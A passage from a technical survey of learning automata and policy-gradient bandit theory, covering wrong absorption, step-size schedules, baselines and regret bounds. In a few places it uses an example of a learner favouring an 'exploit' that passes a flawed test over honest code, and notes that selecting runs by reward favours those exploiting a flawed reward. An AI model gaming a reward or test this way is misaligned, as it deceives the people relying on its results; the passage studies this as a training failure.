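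Williams also reported preliminary experiments in which networks received only a reward on tasks that researchers normally teach with correct answers. REINFORCE often succeeded only if the experimenter chose the reward function carefully, since some of the more obvious ones had "severe false maxima". This problem differs from reward hacking because the reward may describe the goal correctly, but the learner cannot reach it by small improvements from where it starts. A related method that also learned from penalties generally found solutions even with the simpler reward functions. In separate work, Williams and Peng added a reward term for keeping the network's choices varied, which helped certain networks on some tasks.

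For tasks with delayed reward, Williams proposed adding up the derivatives for all the choices in an episode and multiplying the sum by the reward at the end. Good and bad choices therefore get equal credit. The average update still follows the slope, but Williams found this version especially slow.

### Local and global maxima

Phansalkar and Thathachar (1995), in *Local and Global Optimization Algorithms for Generalized Learning Automata*, analysed the long-run behaviour of REINFORCE, which Williams had left open. They confirmed that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward uphill but showed that its parameters can grow without limit. For example, if the first action is better and is chosen with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), expected reward keeps rising as w increases, so no finite weight maximises it.

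Their modified version keeps the parameters bounded and finds local maxima. The bounds also preserve some exploration. If w could not exceed 5, for example, p could not exceed 0.993. But a learner with bounded parameters that started in the wrong region of the two-automaton game would still end up close to B.

To find the global maximum, they added random noise to the updates. The learner then approximately follows the *Langevin equation*, which physicists use for a particle that drifts along a slope while random collisions push it about. The noise strength corresponds to a temperature T, and the density of time the learner spends around a point with expected reward f is proportional to e^(f/T). A companion paper, *Learning the global maximum with parameterized learning automata* (Thathachar and Phansalkar, 1995), applied the method to networks of automata. Phansalkar (1991) had found the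 method difficult to apply directly to action probabilities, and had therefore given each automaton parameters that determined those probabilities.

In the two-automaton game, a temperature of 0.05 would make points near A about 400 times as likely as points near B (e^(0.3/0.05)). To reach A, a pair at B would first have to cross the region where expected reward falls to 0.41, and the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.19/T), where T is the temperature. That factor is about 50 at a temperature of 0.05 and about 200 million at 0.01. Lowering the temperature makes the final result more reliable but can make the wait impractically long.

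### The replicator equation

Economists reached the same average behaviour from the psychological models of the 1950s. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a version of Bush and Mosteller's model in which players of a game learn from their payoffs. They proved that, in a continuous-time limit, the model converges to the *replicator equation* of evolutionary biology:

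rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff).

For the learner, pᵢ is an action probability instead of a strategy's share of a population. With two actions, the right-hand side is the familiar p(1 − p)(d1 − d2). When several players learn at once, each player's payoffs depend on the others' current probabilities, as in the two-automaton game.

In this limit, the step size λ shrinks toward zero while the number of trials grows in proportion to 1/λ. In the 0.8/0.6 example, starting from p = 0.5, the expected rise in p over 1/λ trials is about 0.05 for any small step size. The standard deviation is about 0.42√λ, which is 0.13 for a step of 0.1, 0.04 for 0.01 and 0.004 for 0.0001. If time is measured in units of 1/λ trials, the randomness over any fixed period disappears as the step shrinks, and p follows a single smooth path.

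This makes the equation a good guide to where small-step learners tend to go. Nowé and colleagues summarise that, for linear reward-inaction in games, it implies that every Nash equilibrium is a resting point, every strict one (where switching alone always loses reward) attracts nearby learners, and every resting point that is not an equilibrium is unstable. The path need not come to rest. Sato and Crutchfield (2003) derived similar equations for groups of reinforcement learners and found cycles and chaos in rock-paper-scissors.

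But the equation describes only the rule's average behavior, so it leaves out random absorption. Under the equation, a single automaton has no risk of locking onto the worse action, and it doesn't move at all when the two actions have equal reward probabilities. The limit misses lock-in between equal actions because that takes on the order of 1/λ² trials, and the limit covers only on the order of 1/λ.

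The error can be larger in a game. Suppose two automata each choose heads or tails. One wins 80% of the time when they match and 20% when they differ, and the other wins whenever the first loses. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, and the replicator equation predicts that their action probabilities will circle this equilibrium forever. *Solving Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information Using Learning Automata* (Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen, 2021) points out that absorbing automata cannot settle there, because each converges to a single action. One of them then loses 80% of the time, though it could win 80% of the time by switching. To avoid this, the paper stops the action probabilities short of 0 and 1.

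Two automata with a common reward can also lock onto different actions, even though this outcome is unstable under the averaged rule. In the A/B game, a pair that starts at 0.5 with a step of 0.5 does this in at least one run in 1,000 and then earns a reward only 10% of the time. In *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games*, Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer note that it may be difficult to rule out convergence to such non-equilibrium choices unless the designer tailors the sequence of step sizes to the game. They avoid the problem by perturbing each agent's choices in a way that depends on its current action probabilities.

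## When the learning step shrinks over time: the two-armed bandit theorem of 2004

An obvious remedy for wrong absorption in a single automaton is to shrink the learning step over time. Norman, and Shapiro and Narendra, had considered only fixed steps, under which linear reward-inaction always has some chance of locking onto the worse action. For about thirty years, nobody knew whether shrinking steps could reduce that chance to zero. In *On ergodic two-armed bandits*, Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2014) trace the first criteria to Tarrès's earlier work and the 2004 paper by Lamberton and colleagues.

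That paper presents the rule as a way to divide a fund between two traders. Each day the owners check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the result is good, they move part of the other trader's share to the one they checked. They leave the shares unchanged after a bad result, which is meant to protect the traders' motivation.

### A trap without noise

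Stochastic approximation, the usual theory for rules with shrinking steps, compares a rule with its averaged version. For linear reward-inaction, the averaged version can rest only at 0 or 1. If the first action is better, p in that version climbs from any point between 0 and 1, so p = 1 is stable and p = 0 is an unstable resting point, which mathematicians call a *trap*. A theorem by Kushner and Clark implies that a run which keeps returning to some level above 0 must converge to 1, but it does not rule out runs that converge to 0.

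Other theorems use noise to rule out traps. A ball balanced on a hilltop will roll off if the wind keeps nudging it, and noise should likewise push a learner away from an unstable point. *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (Raimond and Tarrès, 2023) proves modern versions of this result and corrects a widely used theorem from 1996. The theorems require enough random movement in the unstable directions.

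Linear reward-inaction does not supply this noise near p = 0, because the variance of one change in p is at most λ²d1p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0. The variance must vanish there, since random movement in both directions at p = 0 would make the probability negative. Near 0 the automaton seldom tries the better action, and a reward for the worse one lowers p by only λp. Lamberton and colleagues call this a "noiseless trap" and needed a different method to analyse it.

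### Which schedules are safe

Let λₙ be the step on trial n. The steps must add up to infinity, or p may come to rest somewhere between 0 and 1. Lamberton and colleagues consider steps of the form

λₙ = (C/(C + n))^α,

where C is positive and α is greater than 0 and at most 1. For any starting probability between 0 and 1, the probability of wrong absorption is zero exactly when α = 1 and C is at most 1/d2, where d2 is the worse action's reward probability.

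In the 0.8/0.6 example, C can therefore be as large as 1.67. With C = 1, the step is 1/(n + 1), which is safe for any pair of reward probabilities because d2 cannot exceed 1. Every schedule with α below 1 is fallible, including steps that shrink like 1/√n. *Regret of Narendra Shapiro Bandit Algorithms* (Gadat, 2015) lists schedules of this kind as the common choice.

### Why an unbroken run decides the matter

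Suppose the automaton starts with probability x of choosing the better action but happens to take the worse one on every trial. Each reward multiplies p by 1 − λₙ, so after n trials p has shrunk, on average, by the factor

(1 − d2λ₁)(1 − d2λ₂)…(1 − d2λₙ).

Let S be the sum of these factors over the whole run, counting 1 for the first trial. If S is finite, the argument of Lamberton and colleagues shows that the automaton never tries the better action with probability at least

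(1 − x)^S.

For a fixed step λ, the factors form a geometric series with sum S = 1/(d2λ), which gives the paper's lower bound of (1 − x)^(1/(d2λ)). For steps of C/(C + n), the factors shrink like n^(−Cd2). Their sum is C/(Cd2 − 1) when C is greater than 1/d2, and infinite otherwise. The table gives the result for the 0.8/0.6 example with x = 0.5.

| Step on trial n | S | Chance of never trying the better action |
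|---|---|---|
| 10/(10 + n) | 2 | at least 25% |
| 5/(5 + n) | 2.5 | at least 18% |
| 2/(2 + n) | 10 | at least 0.1% |
| 1/(1 + n) | infinite | 0 |

With the last schedule, the chances of trying the better action during such a run would add up to about 21 over the first thousand trials and 350 over the first million. Since the total grows without limit, the automaton is certain to try the better action eventually.

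One more try of the better action is not enough to complete the proof, because p could still sink to 0 with occasional interruptions. Lamberton and colleagues first show that raising the better action's reward probability never lowers p if the same random numbers drive both runs, so they only need to rule out convergence to 0 when the two actions are equally good. In that case, the chance of ending at 0 from the current p is at most the sum of the squares of all the remaining steps, divided by p. For a step of 1/(n + 1), this is about 1/(np). They then prove that np exceeds any given level at some later trial, so the chance of ending at 0 keeps returning to nearly zero. This rules out convergence to 0, because in a run that converged there, that chance would have to approach 1.

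The 2004 paper left a small gap between the schedules it proved safe and those it proved fallible. It gives two schedules that both behave like 1/(d2n) for large n, one safe and the other not. *How fast is the bandit?*, by Lamberton and Pagès, closed the gap for schedules whose steps never increase and whose squared steps have a finite sum, by showing that such a schedule is fallible exactly when S is finite. It also shows that in every run that fails, the learner takes only the worse action from some trial onward.

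### What the threshold depends on

The condition on C depends on the worse action's reward probability, not the better one's. Each reward from the worse action lowers p, which makes the better action less likely to be tried next. If the worse action is rewarded 10% of the time, any C up to 10 is safe, but at 95% the limit is about 1.05.

This matters when a designer changes how strict a test is. Suppose inferior work passes 20% of the time and the designer chooses C = 5, the largest safe value. If a more lenient test lets inferior work pass 40% of the time, the same schedule becomes fallible, even if the pass rate for the best work rises equally.

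Whether a schedule is infallible depends on its late steps, but how often a fallible one fails depends heavily on its early steps. The proof of Norman's upper bound for a fixed step also works for steps that start at that value and then shrink. A schedule of 5/(100 + n) starts just below 0.05, so in the 0.8/0.6 example it fails in at most 0.41% of runs. A schedule of 5/(5 + n) is also fallible, but it fails in at least 18% of runs.

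### Pólya's urn

The safe schedule closely resembles the one in a classical urn problem. An urn contains red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of black balls changes exactly as the probability of choosing one of two actions does under linear reward-inaction when both actions always bring a reward. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the step at the nth draw is 1/(n + 2), and the share of black balls converges to a random limit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

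Lamberton and colleagues extend the comparison to other steps. With a step of 1/(n + 1), each trial adds one ball's worth of weight to the urn, so every trial counts equally. After a reward, all of the weight goes to the chosen colour. After a trial without reward, it is split in the proportions already present, so p does not change. With C above 1, the weight added on trial n grows like n^(C − 1), and with a fixed step it grows exponentially, so a run of recent rewards can outweigh everything the automaton learned before.

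When two actions are equally good and the step is fixed, every run converges to one of them. In the urn, with a step of 1/(n + 1), a starting probability of 0.5 and a reward on every trial, p has a Beta(½, ½) distribution in the limit. Both actions end up with a probability above 1% in about 87% of runs, though the final mixture differs from run to run purely by chance. *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models* (2013) later used tools from the bandit proofs to study urns in which a colour's chance of being drawn is not simply its share of the balls.

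### The cost of certainty

Learning is extremely slow with a step of 1/(n + 1). In *How fast is the bandit?*, Lamberton and Pagès show that the worse action's probability then shrinks like n^(−(d1 − d2)), which is n^(−0.2) in the 0.8/0.6 example. The averaged version of the rule needs about 14 billion trials to move p from 0.5 to 0.99, compared with 460 for a fixed step of 0.05. If the reward probabilities are 0.501 and 0.5, halving the worse action's probability requires multiplying the number of trials by 2^1000.

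Raising C speeds up learning, but raising it too far makes the rule fallible, so Lamberton and Pagès call the procedure very "moral". In the example, a C between 1.25 and 1.67 is still safe, and the automaton can learn at two speeds. In some runs it eventually takes only the better action, and the worse action's probability shrinks like n^(−0.8C). In the others it keeps returning to the worse action, whose probability shrinks like n^(−0.2C). If the better action brings rewards at least twice as often as the worse one, some values of C guarantee both safety and the faster rate, but the designer would have to know the reward probabilities to choose such a value.

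A shrinking step also delays the response to a corrected reward. In the earlier example of the exploit and honest code, an automaton with a step of 1/(n + 1) chooses the exploit about 85% of the time after 10,000 trials, by the averaged rule. If the repair then cuts the exploit's pass rate from 80% to 20%, the automaton takes another 800,000 trials to choose honest code half the time. Unlike an automaton with a fixed step, it is certain to recover, but perhaps too late to be useful.

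### Penalties that fade

In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès extend the rule with a penalty that lowers the chosen action's probability by a fraction ρₙλₙ after a trial without reward. If ρₙ stays constant, the automaton settles on a mixture of the two actions, much as under linear reward-ε-penalty. If ρₙ shrinks to zero, the automaton can converge to choosing only the better action.

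The rule is infallible if the ratio λₙ/ρₙ stays bounded and the products ρₙλₙ add up to infinity. There is no noise at the trap p = 0 to move p away, but near it, penalties for the worse action raise p by about ρₙλₙ(1 − d2) per trial on average. These increases add up to infinity, and because λₙ/ρₙ stays bounded, they outgrow the accumulated noise, so p cannot remain near 0.

If λₙ and ρₙ both shrink like 1/√n, the probability of choosing the worse action also shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the reward probabilities. In the 0.8/0.6 example with both set to 0.5/√n, this probability averages about 1% after some 3,000 trials, once the early swings have died out. A smaller gap between the two reward probabilities makes it larger but does not change how fast it shrinks.

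The penalty also makes the rule competitive on regret. Gadat and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than a constant times √n, provided the worse action's reward probability is at least a fixed amount below 1. Without that condition the constant may be unbounded, because a worse action that is nearly always rewarded is rarely penalized.

Their solution is to penalise the chosen action even when it brings a reward. The best proven bound on regret is then 31.1√(2n) for every pair of reward probabilities, while the worst regret in their simulations was about 0.9√n. After 10,000 trials, these come to about 4,400 and 90 lost rewards. The bound is no use in the 0.8/0.6 example, where always taking the worse action would lose only 2,000. Gadat reports that methods which choose the action with the highest plausible reward have a lower regret, about 0.5√n, but take about a hundred times as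 much computing time.

Another solution makes the step depend on the action probabilities instead of the trial number. Denisov and Walton (2020) study such a rule in *Regret Analysis of a Markov Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-arm Bandits*. When the most likely action is rewarded, the probability q of each other action falls by an amount proportional to q². Even while the automaton keeps choosing the most likely action, q falls only about as fast as 1/n, so the automaton always tries the other actions again.

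With a small enough learning rate (below 1/3 in the 0.8/0.6 example), this rule converges to the best action with probability one, and its regret grows only logarithmically with n. A version whose learning rate falls very slowly with q can be used without knowing the gap, and its regret is only slightly higher. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that a softmax policy gradient in a continuous-time model is sure to converge at any fixed learning rate, if no two actions are equally good.

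### Rewards that are not independent

The 2004 theorem assumes that each trial's reward is independent of earlier ones, which is unrealistic for a trader whose performance drifts with the market. Tarrès and Vandekerkhove instead fix in advance the reward each action would bring on every trial, and require each action's average reward to approach its long-run value slightly faster than 1/log n. This condition is weak, since the average could still be off by several percentage points after a million trials. With independent rewards, the error is typically below a tenth of a point by then.

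Under this condition, the non-increasing schedules that the 2004 paper proved safe still lead to the better action with probability one. The proof first shows that p cannot fall to 0 too quickly, because the automaton keeps returning to the better action. Tarrès and Vandekerkhove call this a "brake phenomenon". The proof then shows that p has a fair chance of escaping each time, so it cannot stay near 0 forever.

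The theorem covers rewards generated by a slowly changing process, such as the state of a market, as long as their averages converge quickly enough. But the rewards on offer must not depend on the automaton's actions, so the theorem does not cover a learner whose choices change the rewards available later, for example by wearing out a machine or prompting a designer to revise a test.

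## Policy gradients: the same failure found again and partly cured, 2020 to 2026

Shrinking the steps can ensure that linear reward-inaction is never absorbed at a wrong action, but it then learns too slowly to be useful. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers found wrong absorption again in policy gradient methods, which grew out of REINFORCE. They also found that the simplest of these methods avoids it without shrinking its steps. Nearly all of their proofs concern the problem studied for learning automata, a single choice repeated many times with fixed reward probabilities.

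### Plain and natural gradients

A *softmax policy* keeps a score θ(a) for each action and chooses the action with probability

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b).

Only the differences between scores affect the action probabilities. With two actions, the difference θ(1) − θ(2) equals the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the first action. Log-odds of 0 mean p is 50%, 4.6 mean 99%, and 6.9 mean 99.9%.

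The plain gradient update follows from REINFORCE. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the learner raises θ(a) by ηr(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other score θ(b) by ηrπ(b), where η is the learning rate. With two actions, rewarding the first therefore raises its log-odds by 2ηr(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing it before the update.

The *natural gradient* measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the scores. When a policy is nearly certain, even a large change in the scores hardly alters the probabilities, so the natural gradient changes the scores more. For a softmax policy, it adds ηr/π(a) to the score of the action taken. With two actions, a reward r for the first, which has probability p, raises its log-odds by ηr/p.

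Linear reward-inaction does almost the same thing. A reward for the first action turns p into p + λ(1 − p) and multiplies 1 − p by 1 − λ, so the log-odds rise by

ln[1 + λ(1 − p)/p] − ln(1 − λ).

When λ is small compared with p, the first term is about λ(1 − p)/p and the second is about λ, so their sum is about λ/p. This is the natural gradient update with η = λ and a reward of 1. The table compares the three rules for a step or learning rate of 0.1.

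| Probability of the action before its reward | Rise in log-odds: linear reward-inaction | Rise in log-odds: natural gradient | Rise in log-odds: plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 10.0 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.002 |

The first two rules differ much only when the action was very unlikely. If its probability was 1%, a single reward raises it to 11% under linear reward-inaction and to 99.6% under the natural gradient.

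The bottom row shows why wrong absorption happens. If the learner keeps taking the worse action and is rewarded each time, the first two rules move the log-odds by about 0.1 or more per reward, so the better action's probability shrinks exponentially, and in some runs the learner never tries it again. Under the plain gradient, each update is proportional to the better action's probability. After n rewards that probability is about 1/(2ηn), and since the sum of 1/n is infinite, the learner is certain to try the better action eventually.

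This safety makes the plain gradient slower. Under linear reward-inaction, the average pull on the log-odds is λ(d1 − d2) per trial, whatever the value of p. Under the plain gradient it is 2η(d1 − d2)p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p nears 1. In the 0.8/0.6 example, the averaged version of linear reward-inaction with a step of 0.1 takes 230 trials to move p from 0.5 to 0.99 and another 115 to reach 0.999. The plain gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 2,700 trials for the first stage and 22,600 for the second.

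### Baselines and early commitment

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved that the natural gradient can lock onto a worse action. In their two-action problem, the reward is always 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one. The learner subtracts a fixed baseline b from each reward before updating, and the proof applies to any b below zero.

A baseline of −1 has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards, so the learner responds as if the rewards were 2 and 1. Each time it takes an action, that action becomes more likely, so an early run of the worse action can continue forever. The paper's explicit lower bound on the chance of this is zero for a learner that starts with even odds. Direct calculation shows that such a learner takes the worse action on every trial in about 0.2% of runs at a learning rate of 0.1, and in about 24% at 0.5.

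Other runs try the better action a few times and still settle on the worse one. Chung and colleagues ran the learner 100 times at each of three learning rates, with 200 trials per run. It converged to the worse action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest. It also converged soonest at the highest rate, the same trade-off between speed and accuracy that Norman had found with linear reward-inaction.

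Any baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this problem, though researchers usually recommend baselines because they can reduce the variance of the updates (how widely the updates scatter around their average).

To separate the two effects, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give the updates equal variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*, so it is the same at b* + ½ and b* − ½. They used three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and an unfavourable start in which the learner chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. All 15 plotted runs with the higher baseline converged to the best action, but some with the lower baseline ended on the action with reward 0.7.

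Some runs with b* itself, the minimum-variance baseline, also failed. This baseline can fall below 0.7, the reward of the second-best action, and taking that action then makes the agent more likely to take it again. The paper proves that in this problem b* can lead to permanent failure, while a noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with probability one. But to set such a baseline, the designer would need to know the two highest rewards.

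A low baseline makes a learner commit early because nearly every outcome, including the mediocre outcomes of its first attempts, counts as a success. A high baseline makes most outcomes count as failures, so the learner moves away from what it has just tried and keeps its choices varied for longer. If the baseline is too high, the learner may never settle. If it is above the best reward, every action becomes less likely each time the learner takes it.

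The usual choice in practice is the policy's own average reward, which starts low and rises as the learner improves. In the three-action problem it led every plotted run to the best action, though slowly. It also has an advantage for anyone who specifies rewards. If a designer adds a constant to every reward, an average-reward baseline rises by the same amount and cancels it. A fixed baseline does not, so a change that leaves the ranking of the actions untouched can still make the learner lock in sooner. (GRPO, a common method for training language models, takes its baseline from the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.)

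The effect also appeared in a task with many steps. An agent started in one room of a four-room grid, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the adjacent rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the natural gradient settled on behaviour that reached no goal. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward but did not fully converge. The plain gradient gave less clear results on this grid. Baseline offsets of the same size made little difference, and when the researchers scaled the offsets to the size of the updates, the higher baseline reduced performance.

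Chung and colleagues trace the problem to learners that choose their own data. An unlucky update makes the better action rarer, so fewer later trials can correct it. They fix this by picking actions from a separate policy that keeps every action's probability above a floor, and dividing each update by the probability that policy gave the chosen action. If the floor shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the trial number, the natural gradient converges in probability to the best action whatever the baseline. The floor applies only to the policy that gathers data, so the learned policy can still approach certainty, unlike an automaton with a floor placed directly on its action probabilities.

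### Speed against certainty

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the lock-in result to any number of actions and asked what a learner must give up to avoid lock-in. In an idealised setting where the learner has the exact gradient, the natural gradient's shortfall from the best reward shrinks exponentially, while the plain gradient's shrinks only like 1/t. When the learner has to estimate the gradient from its own choices, the plain gradient still converges to the best action, but the natural gradient sometimes fails to. A third method, which rescales every gradient to the same length, also converges quickly with exact gradients but can fail with estimated ones.

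Their explanation uses what they call the *committal rate* of an action, which measures how fast the total probability of all the other actions falls when the learner is forced to take that action on every trial. If that probability falls like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. The rate is infinite for the natural gradient, where the fall is exponential, and 1 for the plain softmax gradient at any constant learning rate.

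Mei and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The limit is 1 because, in the same sum as before, the chances of trying something else add up to infinity if they shrink like 1/t, but to a finite number if they shrink like 1/t^α with α above 1.

The 2004 theorem on linear reward-inaction fits this description. With steps of C/(C + n), if a learner keeps taking the worse action, the better one's probability shrinks roughly as n^(−Cd2), so the committal rate is Cd2. The safe schedules had C at most 1/d2, which keeps the committal rate at or below 1. In general, though, a low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient. A learner that never updates has a committal rate of zero, and so does one whose baseline exceeds every reward and whose policy wanders indefinitely.

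A fast learner needs a high committal rate for the best action, since it cannot approach certainty faster than it would by taking that action every time. This leads to the paper's main theorem. A learner without outside information can have at most one of two properties:

- it converges to the best action with probability one;
- it has some chance of converging to a single action faster than order 1/t.

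If it is certain to succeed, then, it is no faster than order 1/t, and if it is faster, it sometimes fails.

"Without outside information" means that the committal rate is the same for the best action and at least one worse action, because the learner can't know in advance which action is best. The theorem also assumes that the learner gathers data with its own policy, and that no other sequence of choices of the same length would make the best action more likely than taking it on every trial. A baseline between the two highest rewards breaks the assumption of equal committal rates. The learner then commits quickly to the best action and never to any other, so it converges exponentially fast and with certainty.

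The proof covers only fixed, noise-free, positive rewards. This makes the result more surprising, since a learner in that setting could identify the best action by trying each action once and remembering the results, though a policy-gradient learner keeps no such record. For noisy rewards, older lower bounds on regret imply that no learner can make its average loss shrink faster than order 1/t on every problem, because telling two similar actions apart takes many samples.

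Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why the same reinforcement learning algorithm often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. Popular algorithms such as PPO build on the natural gradient and may share both its speed and its failures. This is plausible, but the theorem does not analyse PPO itself, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

The paper's remedy is to run several learners and keep the best one. If each run fails 14% of the time, three independent runs all fail only about 0.3% of the time, and each can still learn quickly. The designer has to pick the best run by its reward, so this method helps with wrong absorption but not with a reward that measures the wrong thing. If the reward is flawed, the method would select the run that exploited the flaw most successfully.

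### Any learning rate, eventually

Earlier proofs that the plain gradient converges with noisy rewards required a learning rate that shrank or was extremely small. *Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei and several of the same co-authors, removed that condition. With any constant learning rate, the plain softmax gradient converges to the best action with probability one if rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward.

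The first part of the proof shows that the learner cannot take a single action forever. If it did so from some trial onward, the probabilities of the other actions would have to add up to a finite number over the rest of the run. Every later change in the scores is proportional to those probabilities, so the scores would move only a finite distance in total. Every action would then keep a probability above some fixed positive level, and the learner would be certain to try the others again, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

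The learner therefore chooses at least two actions infinitely often. With only two actions, the steady drift toward the better one eventually outweighs the accumulated noise. With more, the proof must also rule out a learner that alternates forever between two inferior actions. It shows that, among the actions chosen infinitely often, the worst one's probability keeps falling relative to the best action's. The ratio eventually becomes too low for the learner to choose the worst one infinitely often and the best action only finitely often.

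The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence can take. In the paper's simulations, four actions had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million trials. The best earlier theorem for a constant learning rate would have allowed a rate of about 0.00007. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three in ten were.

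The 0.8/0.6 example shows how long such a delay can last. If a learner starts with even odds, no baseline and a learning rate of 10, its first reward moves the log-odds by 10. In 43% of runs, that reward comes from the worse action. The better action's probability is then about one in 22,000, and further rewards for the worse action keep reducing it. In the next million trials, about 59% of these runs, or a quarter of all runs, never try the better action. Every such wait ends, but the average wait is infinite because the chance of still waiting after n trials shrinks only like n^(−1/12). At a learning rate of 100, the first reward leaves the other action with a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, and no practical training run would recover.

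The size of the reward matters as much as the learning rate, because the update multiplies the two. If a designer raises the reward for passing a test from 1 to 100 and changes nothing else, a learning rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a rate of 10 with the original reward.

At moderate rates, convergence with certainty has practical value, especially when somebody corrects the reward late. In the earlier example of the exploit and honest code, the averaged plain gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the probability of honest code to about 0.3% after 10,000 trials. If a repair then cuts the exploit's pass rate to 20%, the learner needs about 5,000 more trials to choose honest code half the time. This is half the time it spent learning, because the new gap between the actions is twice the old one. Linear reward-inaction with a fixed step would probably never recover from such a long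 run, and the safe shrinking schedule of 2004 would take about 800,000 trials.

### What the learner loses along the way

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, divided the regret of the plain gradient into two parts. The first comes from ordinary learning and grows only logarithmically with the number of trials at any constant learning rate. The second comes from runs in which the best action fails to stand out, and it depends on how the learning rate compares with the gap between the actions.

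For two actions with gap Δ and rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that the regret after T trials is at most

ln(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/[2η(Δ − ηC)],

where C is slightly above 1 for small learning rates and ηC must be less than Δ. In the 0.8/0.6 example with a learning rate of 0.1, the bound is about 44 lost rewards after 10,000 trials and 67 after a million. Linear reward-inaction with a step of 0.1 loses roughly 100 and 10,000.

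The paper also gives a looser condition for rewards that are usually small or rare. For yes-or-no rewards it works out as

ηC < 1 − d2/d1,

so the safe learning rate depends only on the ratio of the two reward probabilities, as the risk of wrong absorption does under linear reward-inaction.

If the learning rate η exceeds the gap Δ by more than a small margin, regret on some problems grows roughly like T^(1 − Δ/η), or faster. When η is five times Δ, this is T^0.8. To test the threshold, Baudry and colleagues used two actions that each gave a reward of 1 or −1, with an average of 0.1 for one and zero for the other. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs that lost more than a learner choosing by coin toss would lose on average.

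| Trials | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

The failures in every column would fall to zero if the runs were long enough. As the runs grew from 5,000 to 20,000 trials, failures fell by a factor of more than ten in the first column but by less than a quarter in the last. A single learner trained at the highest rate and stopped at 20,000 trials would still have a 15.5% chance of ending up worse than random choice, even though the algorithm converges to the best action with probability one.

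The designer rarely knows the gap, but Baudry and colleagues show that a learning rate of √(ln T/T), which depends only on the planned number of trials T, keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(T ln T) for any two actions. For 10,000 trials the learning rate is about 0.03, and the bound in the 0.8/0.6 example rises from 44 lost rewards to about 110.

### When there are many actions

With two actions, the average pull is always toward the better one. With three or more, it may not be. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation of the plain gradient and writes out the average change in the best action's score minus a rival's:

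η[π(rival) × (the rival's gap) + (π(best) − π(rival)) × (current average shortfall)].

The second term is negative whenever the rival is ahead. Suppose the best action pays 0.9 on average, the rival 0.8 and all the others nothing, and the learner currently chooses the best action 10% of the time and the rival 20%. Its average reward is 0.25, which is 0.65 less than the best action pays. The expression comes to η(0.02 − 0.065), so the rival pulls further ahead on average even though it pays less. Both actions pay far more than the learner's average, so the learner strengthens both, but it strengthens the rival more because it chooses the rival more often.

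Lattimore uses this effect to construct a difficult case, with two good actions that are hard to tell apart and many bad ones. While the learner is abandoning the bad actions, it in effect picks one of the two good ones at random. By the time the bad actions have gone, the learner may be choosing the other good action too rarely for it to recover in the time available. In this case, regret grows in proportion to the number of trials unless the learning rate is of order Δ² or smaller, where Δ is the gap between the two good actions. For a gap of 0.01, that means a rate on the order of 0.0001 or smaller.

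A regret guarantee for ordinary discrete trials followed in Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that changes in a predictable direction on average, so that its total change limits something harder to measure, in this case the regret. For k actions and n trials, regret is at most of order k ln(k) ln(n)/η if the learning rate is no larger than

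(smallest gap)² / [120 × (largest gap) × ln(nk)].

The result allows several actions to tie for best, which *Small steps no more* did not. But its learning rates are tiny. In the 0.8/0.6 example with 10,000 trials, the limit is about 0.00017, and at that rate the averaged learner would move p only from 0.5 to 0.54 by the end. Lattimore calls the requirement "disappointing". (An earlier paper by Mei and colleagues had claimed logarithmic regret without the ln(nk) factor, but Baudry and colleagues found a small error in its argument.)

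*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* later relaxed the condition. If a single action is best and the reward noise has a variance of 1, regret grows logarithmically when the learning rate is below twice the smallest gap divided by the number of actions. Baudry and colleagues had conjectured a limit of this form and had shown that the rate must shrink as actions are added, because an update to the best action's score is the same with one inferior action as with a hundred identical ones.

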